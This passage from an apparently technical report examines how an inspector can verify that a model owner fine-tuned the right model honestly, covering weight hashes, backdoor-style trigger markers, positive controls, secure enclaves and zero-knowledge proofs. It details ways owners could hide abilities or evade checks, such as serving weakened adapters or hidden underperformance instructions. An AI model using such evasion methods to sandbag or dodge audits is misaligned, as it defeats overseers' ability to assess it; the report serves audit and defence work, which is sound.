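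Complete token scores would allow another check. A language model multiplies an internal vector of length d_h by a fixed output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, so all possible sets of scores lie in a space with at most d_h dimensions. Cai and colleagues explain how an auditor can recover d_h and the space from enough answers, without a reference model. If the inspector's adapters don't change the output matrix, the space should be the same before and after training. This check would detect a sibling model with a different output matrix, but not a weakened copy with the same one. No well-known service returns complete scores, so the inspector would have to negotiate for them.

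### Seeing more than the answer

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much internal access helps an auditor detect false responses. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, each to sort inputs of five numbers into two classes. In half the cases, a simulated developer answered the auditor's query with the classifier's response to a different input. The developer chose a nearby input that the classifier had put in the other class with similar confidence, so the false response looked plausible.

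The auditor's detector received the query and the response. When the response was only the predicted class, the detector's AUC was about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the score behind the prediction raised the AUC by 0.08 on average. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by another 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but only when the detector received more than the prediction.

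Cen and Alur earlier argued for black-box evidence on the assumption that the answer to a query comes from the system under audit. That assumption fails in the new experiment because the answer belongs to another query, which makes black-box access useless.

The result doesn't transfer directly to language models. A class prediction carries at most one bit, while a long answer carries far more, which is why text-based tests can detect some substitutions. The simulated developer also changed the input, not the model. Internal values could help in a real inspection, but with hosted access the owner supplies those too. Goyal and colleagues expect consistent false values across many layers to be harder to produce than a single false output, but an owner who runs a different model can report that model's actual values.

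In a separate experiment, they tested lie detection in language models. A detector with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts (0.92 versus 0.90). With full access and the most data, detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but 0.67 on other kinds. An inspector who trains a detector on known substitutes could have similar trouble detecting a substitute that the owner built in an unfamiliar way.

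### Publishing a hash of the weights

An owner can commit to one set of weights without revealing them. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, define a cryptographic commitment as:

com = Commit(m; ρ)

Here m is the model, ρ is a random number and com is the code that the owner publishes. The code must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the model, and binding, meaning that the owner can't later show a different model that matches it. A published hash of the weights works much the same way. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a provider publishes such a hash to commit to the model that its later answers must come from.

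The owner should make the commitment before the inspector names the target ability or uploads any data, so that an owner who wants to cheat would have to prepare a weakened copy in advance. The commitment should also cover only one model per name, because an owner who published hashes for both the genuine model and a weakened copy could choose between them later.

A hash alone doesn't show which weights the service used for training. An inspector with the file can check it against the hash, and Tlaie and Farrell recommend doing so before an evaluation so that nobody can substitute a simpler or "sanitized" model. An inspector without the file needs some other link between the hash and the computation, such as certified hardware or a proof of training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines hashed records of the computation with protected hardware. Without such a link, a hash is mainly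 a deterrent, because anyone can check the weights against it if they leak or the owner publishes them years later.

Even a reliable link doesn't identify the model. Lim and Yong note in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) that a commitment "binds particular weights, not a marketing name". For a proprietary model, Cai and colleagues treat the name as a label for whatever weights have the published hash. The inspector can confirm that the label always refers to the same weights, but the owner could have attached the label to a weakened copy from the start.

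### When the inspector holds the file

With full weight access, the inspector knows which file was trained, because the inspector loads it and runs the job. The same is true with LoRA-only access if the fixed copy of the model is on the inspector's machines. If it is on the owner's machines, the inspector needs at least a trustworthy way to hash the weights before and after the run.

The owner may still have handed over the wrong file. The inspector can look for signs of this by reversing the usual equality test, using the file as the reference and comparing its answers with those of the owner's public service. The inspector can then use every test that needs the weights. If the file is wrong, all of the public answers come from a different model, rather than 10% or 20%. A close match on prompts about the target ability would be good evidence that the file is the model customers use, or something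 very like it.

An unreleased model has no public service to compare it with. Studying the file closely may not help much either. In the auditing game, the blue team never noticed Yew's padding, even though it had the weights.

No test on a file can show that the owner has nothing better. An owner could hand over a model that it really uses and keep back a later checkpoint or a stronger model. A failed fine-tuning run would then support a conclusion only about the file. To extend that conclusion to the owner, the inspector would need other evidence, such as records of large training runs or interviews with staff.

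## Whether the owner carried out the training as asked

An owner can train the right model and still spoil the run through interference, which means departing from the training the inspector requested or altering the trained model's outputs. Like substitution, interference raises s, the chance that the owner spoils a run when the model has the ability. Several checks can detect interference, but most cover only one part of the run.

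### Where an owner can interfere

| Stage | What the owner might do |
|---|---|
| Data | Remove the relevant demonstrations, change their answers, or add examples that teach the model to underperform |
| Training | Make fewer passes over the data or use a lower learning rate |
| Trained model | Serve an early checkpoint, an adapter from another job or a weakened adapter |
| Answers | Add a hidden instruction to the prompt or replace good answers with worse ones |

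*Trusting What You Cannot See* describes a customer who pays for three passes over 100,000 examples and receives a model trained for one pass over 50,000, a sixth of the work. That provider wants to save computing power. An owner hiding an ability can do nearly all the requested training and still keep it hidden, so a check designed to catch providers who cut training short may miss the interference.

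The owner could easily weaken an adapter after training it. A LoRA adapter adds (α/r)BA to a weight matrix, so halving α when the model answers questions halves the change. In one locked model described earlier, accuracy stayed low until an edit had moved the model about 61% of the way to its unlocked state. If an adapter works similarly, serving it at half strength would keep the ability hidden, and the owner could still show the inspector a genuine loss curve from a complete training run.

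### Honest faults

Ordinary errors can look the same. A service may load the wrong checkpoint, cut off long examples or replace a requested setting with its default. These faults lower d, the chance that an honest run reveals the ability, because they can make a run fail whether or not the model has it. If such errors make 5% of runs fail, d falls from 0.95 to about 0.90. With s at 0.1, a failed run then favors absence by 5.3 to 1 instead of 6.9 to 1.

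Repeating the job helps with occasional errors but not with an owner who spoils every run. A fault that affects runs on both cooking and hacking data is probably a bug, but if only the hacking runs fail, the cause could be interference, screening or a real lack of ability in the model.

### Markers planted in the training data

An inspector can test whether the owner used the data by planting examples in it that teach the model a recognizable response. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called vTune, which adds a trigger phrase to the end of some prompts and an improbable signature phrase to the start of the matching answers. A model trained on these examples should produce the signature when a prompt contains the trigger, while a model not trained on them almost certainly won't.

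The researchers tried this on OpenAI's fine-tuning service with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. After three passes over the data, every marker worked. The chance of passing the test by guessing the signature was around 10⁻⁴⁰, so the test rules out that the owner simply returned the original model, but not that they trained on only some of the data.

How much missing data the test can detect depends on the pass mark. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments required only 10% of the markers to work. With 50 markers, an owner who trained on a random fifth of the data would keep about ten and pass roughly 98% of the time.

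A stricter test would use 20 different markers, each in its own example, and require all of them to work. If the owner trains on a random 80% of the examples, the chance that every marker survives is:

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012, or 1.2%

This calculation assumes that the model can learn a marker from a single example. vTune repeats the same trigger and signature in all its planted examples, and in one experiment five examples were enough but one or two were not. Including several copies of each of the 20 markers would make them easier to learn but missing data harder to notice. If each marker had five copies and the model needed any three to learn it, the model could still learn all 20 about 30% of the time after a fifth of the data was lost. More passes over single copies might avoid this.

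Markers also fail in honest runs. On two open models, between 36% and 100% of the planted examples worked, depending on the model and dataset. If each of 20 markers works 98% of the time, all 20 will work in only 67% of honest runs. Requiring at least 18 of the 20 to work would pass 99% of honest runs, but also 16% of runs that used 80% of the data.

An owner with something to hide would remove the demonstrations of the target ability, such as hacking, and keep everything else, including any markers in the ordinary examples. The inspector should therefore plant the markers in the demonstrations themselves.

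Even then, an owner who found the trigger and signature could keep them and replace the rest of the answer with something useless. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for planted phrases, it found them only in a small dataset where they appeared in 10 of 100 examples. In two of their five datasets, a search for repeated ten-word phrases found part of the signature after covering only 0.5% of the examples, though Zhang and colleagues consider such searches unreliable because the owner doesn't know how long the signature is. Using 20 different markers would make this kind of search harder because no single phrase would repeat often.

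The inspector could also build the marker into the skill itself, for example by putting the steps of every demonstrated attack in an unusual but workable order. An owner who replaced the demonstrations would probably destroy the marker too.

Markers test little of the later stages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that vTune can't show how many passes the owner made over the data, or whether it trained every weight or only adapters. An owner that trains the model fully and then filters its answers will also pass the marker test, because it can leave the answers to marker prompts unchanged and weaken only those about hacking.

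### Positive controls

A positive control is a fine-tuning run on an ability that the inspector knows the model has. If the control fails, something is wrong with the service or the inspector's method. Controls are good at catching unintentional faults, because these affect the control as much as the real test.

They can also catch interference if the owner can't tell which run is the real test. Suppose the inspector submits ten jobs that look alike, nine of them controls, and the owner spoils each one with probability q. The chance that it spoils the real test and leaves every control alone is:

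q(1 − q)⁹

Suppose the owner cannot tell the real test from the nine controls and spoils each job independently with probability q. The chance that it spoils only the real test is then at most 3.9%, reached when q is 0.1. If the owner can recognize the real test, it can spoil that job alone every time, so the success of the nine controls is not evidence against interference.

The owner can often recognize a test easily. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could identify test prompts by hash, by text matching or by similarity to known test questions. A file of hacking demonstrations would stand out among nine control files of recipes. The controls therefore have to come from the same field as the target ability, so the inspector needs to know of closely related abilities that the model definitely has.

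If the owner has published the weights of its older models, the inspector can use them for comparison. Suppose the inspector fine-tunes one of them on its own machines, and the model then solves 30 of 100 hacking exercises. A newer and generally stronger model from the same owner should probably solve most of those 30 after the same training. If it doesn't, the inspector has reason to doubt that the owner carried out the training as asked. But the owner could let the new model match the old one and hide only the abilities gained since.

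### Downloading the adapter

Some services let customers download the adapter they have trained. The file contains only changes to the model's weights, so someone without the original weights can't run it. They can check its rank, which layers it covers, and whether B is still all zeros, which would mean training had not changed the model. They can't tell whether the adapter brings out the target ability.

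An inspector who also has the original weights can run the model at full strength on a trusted machine, where filters on the owner's service don't apply. The inspector can also repeat the training and compare the results. But anyone with the weights and enough computing power could have done the training without the owner, so the download mainly saves work.

For a closed model, the adapter is still worth keeping as evidence. If the owner later publishes the original weights, the inspector can check whether the adapter performed as badly as it seemed to through the service. An owner might refuse to provide the adapter, since the dimensions of its matrices reveal something about the model's architecture.

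### Training records that can be re-run

Training is a long sequence of calculations, so the owner can save intermediate results and let someone else repeat parts of the sequence. An early version of this idea, proof-of-learning, dates from 2021. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the owner saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the examples used in each batch, signatures of the data and the training settings. A checker loads one saved copy, repeats the training steps up to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

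The two sets of weights rarely match exactly because different machines round numbers differently, so the checker has to accept small discrepancies. Researchers, including the method's inventors, later found ways to cheat within that tolerance. The checker also needs the weights, so the original method doesn't work for a closed model.

Checking the training steps can still reveal things that testing the finished model does not. *PoTS* (2025) reports that checks made after training have trouble detecting dishonesty in the early steps and small changes to the weights. It proposes checking training step by step, and reports that examining only a model's last layers is enough to detect backdoors. An owner who wants to block an ability could alter other layers, so checking only the last layers may not be reliable in an inspection.

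### Trusted hardware

A secure enclave can let the inspector check a closed model's training without seeing its weights. The processor signs a certificate identifying the program the enclave is running. An inspector who trusts the processor can then trust the program's result, even though the machine belongs to the owner.

Running all the training in an enclave is usually impractical. *Trusting What You Cannot See* tested an enclave with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the only model that fit was the image model ViT-Large. Training it there took 211 seconds, compared with 7 seconds normally. Some newer graphics processors have their own protected mode, but support varies by chip.

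The paper's system, AFTUNE, trains the model on ordinary processors and uses the enclave only for checking. It divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few training steps. At the edges of each block, the owner saves the internal values and sends the inspector their hashes, so the owner can't change the records later without detection. The inspector then picks blocks for the enclave to recalculate. The enclave reports only whether the results match the records, so the weights stay secret.

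Each block's inputs are a neighboring block's outputs, so the checks link together in a chain. The inspector's own data and a hash of the original model are at the ends of the chain. The owner must publish this hash before the two sides agree on any training. The system can therefore detect missing data, skipped steps and a changed learning rate, but the owner could still have published the hash of a weakened model.

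Checking only some of the blocks saves time. If the owner has tampered with a fraction ρ of them and the inspector checks m at random, the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

P(detect) ≈ 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵐ

If 100 of 1,000 blocks are altered, checking ten at random gives a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. Such checks work well against a provider who cuts corners throughout the run. But an owner who is hiding an ability might need to cheat only once, by swapping in altered weights for a few layers, and could then carry out every later step correctly.

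A run that searches for a hidden ability may be short enough to check completely. For example, 100 training steps on a 48-layer model, split into blocks of four layers and eight steps, give 12 × 13 = 156 blocks. Checking ten at random would find a single altered block only 6% of the time. Checking all 156 would take about two and a half hours at 58 seconds each, the time the researchers measured for Qwen2.5-14B, plus some time to prepare the records. Several enclaves could share the work.

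The system can also check LoRA training, which took about 15% longer with recording. In that experiment the adapters covered only attention layers, where LoRA works less well.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner convince the inspector that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights. It then proves that the training steps, starting from those weights and using the agreed data, lead to the final adapter. The inspector can check the proof on any computer without trusting the owner's machines.

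The difficulty is the amount of computation such proofs require. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues cited a system that needed 15 minutes per training step for a network with about 10 million parameters. Liao, Wang and colleagues have since produced proofs of LoRA training for models with up to 13 billion parameters (*VeriLoRA*, 2026). A step on one example took 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model and 249 seconds for the slowest 13-billion-parameter model. Checking a proof took less than four seconds. The researchers describe the method as about 1,000 times slower than ordinary training, but their figures for the smallest model, 122 seconds compared with 0.89 seconds for ordinary training, give a factor of about 140.

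A small inspection is already affordable at these speeds. Training on 160 demonstrations for five passes means processing 800 examples, and at 249 seconds each, the proofs would take about 55 hours on one A100 graphics processor. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a trillion-parameter model would need about 4,300 processor-hours. A large company could pay for that, but the estimate goes far beyond the sizes that Liao and colleagues tested.

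Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, combine the proofs of individual steps into one file of about 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than a fifth of a second to check. They report that proving each step took 17 to 31 seconds for adapters of rank 8 and 16. Their system replaces some of the model's arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove. This made the trained models 2% to 3% worse on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but a loss that small should rarely hide an ability.

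The table compares the methods. The first two rows use results from *Trusting What You Cannot See*, and the last uses results from Liao and colleagues.

| Method | Largest model tested | Cost | What the inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training in an enclave | ViT-Large | About 31 times the normal training time | The processor |
| Recorded training, checked in an enclave | Qwen2.5-14B | 14% to 32% more training time for full fine-tuning, plus 25 to 84 seconds per block checked | The processor |
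| Zero-knowledge proof of LoRA training | 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds per example | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof |

### Checking the answers too

A perfect proof of training does not show that the answers came from the trained model. Let s be 0.1 and d be 0.95, and suppose that half of the dishonest owners interfere with the training and half with the answers. A proof that catches all the first group and none of the second leaves a 0.05 chance of undetected interference. The chance that a model with the ability passes the check and still fails the test is then:

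0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095

With the proof, the failure favors absence by about 10.5 to 1, compared with 6.9 to 1 without it. If the inspector could also verify the answers, the ratio would rise to about 22 to 1.

Zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow to verify long answers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* cites a system that needs up to 15 minutes for each token from a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 one-letter answers would take 25 hours, but 100 answers of 500 tokens would take more than 500 days on one machine.

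AFTUNE can check answers much faster. In its tests, recalculating part of the model's work on a request took 4 to 15 seconds, and recording made the model 8% to 25% slower to respond. But the owner must run the model with 32-bit numbers, because with the 16-bit format that the researchers used for training, rounding errors were about as large as the changes an attacker would need to alter an answer. They did not find this problem in the training checks, where a successful attack required much larger changes to the weights.

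An owner could also cheat during random sampling by repeatedly picking the less helpful of several likely tokens and attributing the result to chance. The inspector can prevent this by requiring that the model always output its most likely token. The enclave should also check the exact text that went into the model, which would expose a hidden instruction to underperform.

### Inspectors inside the owner's building

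Someone who works alongside the owner's staff can read the training code, watch a job start and ask engineers about anything that looks odd. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An outsider with only an API could not have done this work.

Companies have gradually given evaluators more access. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. Raw reasoning could help an inspector detect interference with the answers, since a model secretly instructed to underperform may mention the instruction there. The project's purpose, however, was to assess the risk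 from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies, not to detect such interference.

An inspector would need explicit permission to choose the fine-tuning data, start the job and query the resulting model. Being allowed into the building or given an internal model to test doesn't necessarily include that permission.

Even with permission to train, a person in the room sees only what the computers display. A progress bar and a falling loss curve could come from a different job. Having someone on site may help mainly because more of the owner's staff would have to take part in any deception or keep quiet about it. That person can also request an unplanned repeat of the job, which gives the owner less time to prepare.

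### When the owner is a rival state

These arrangements mostly depend on the owner being a company that wants the inspection to go well, or at least has to obey the same courts as the inspector. A foreign government that controls the building, the machines and the staff is a much harder case. The framework by Hurel and colleagues covers evaluation companies and independent researchers, and explicitly leaves out government regulators. Tlaie and Farrell doubt that an international AI regulator is realistic in the near term, so inspectors could not count on one to settle disputes.

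Markers work as well against a state as against a company, because the inspector needs only the training file and the model's answers. They also have the same weaknesses, and a state can assign more people to finding them. Positive controls are likely to work less well if the state knows exactly which ability it is hiding and can have experts examine every job. An adapter is of little use as evidence unless the inspector expects to get the original weights eventually.

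Trusted hardware is weaker when the owner has the machine. The owner can open the case, tap the connection between the processor and its memory, and spend months looking for a flaw. AFTUNE excludes attacks on the enclave from its analysis. The certificate also depends on the chip's manufacturer. If a company in the owner's country made the chip, the inspector has to trust that company not to sign false certificates for its government. If a company in the inspector's country made it, the owner may fear that the chip contains a hidden way to steal the weights.

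Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem because the inspector can check them on their own computers. A state that runs every computer in the building can't produce a valid proof of training that didn't happen, unless it breaks the cryptography or finds a flaw in the proof software. But it can commit to a weakened model at the start, filter the answers at the end or claim that its model is too large for the method.

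Human inspectors would also have less freedom. The host government could decide which rooms they enter and which engineers they meet, and an engineer who revealed a deception might go to prison. Inspectors would gain more from bringing their own computers. For example, they could bring several identical machines and let the owner pick some at random to take apart and search for hidden transmitters. The training would run on one of the others, in a room guarded by both sides, and the owner would keep or destroy that machine afterward so that the weights never leave. The inspector would then control the training and the answers, and would mainly worry about whether the owner had loaded the right model.
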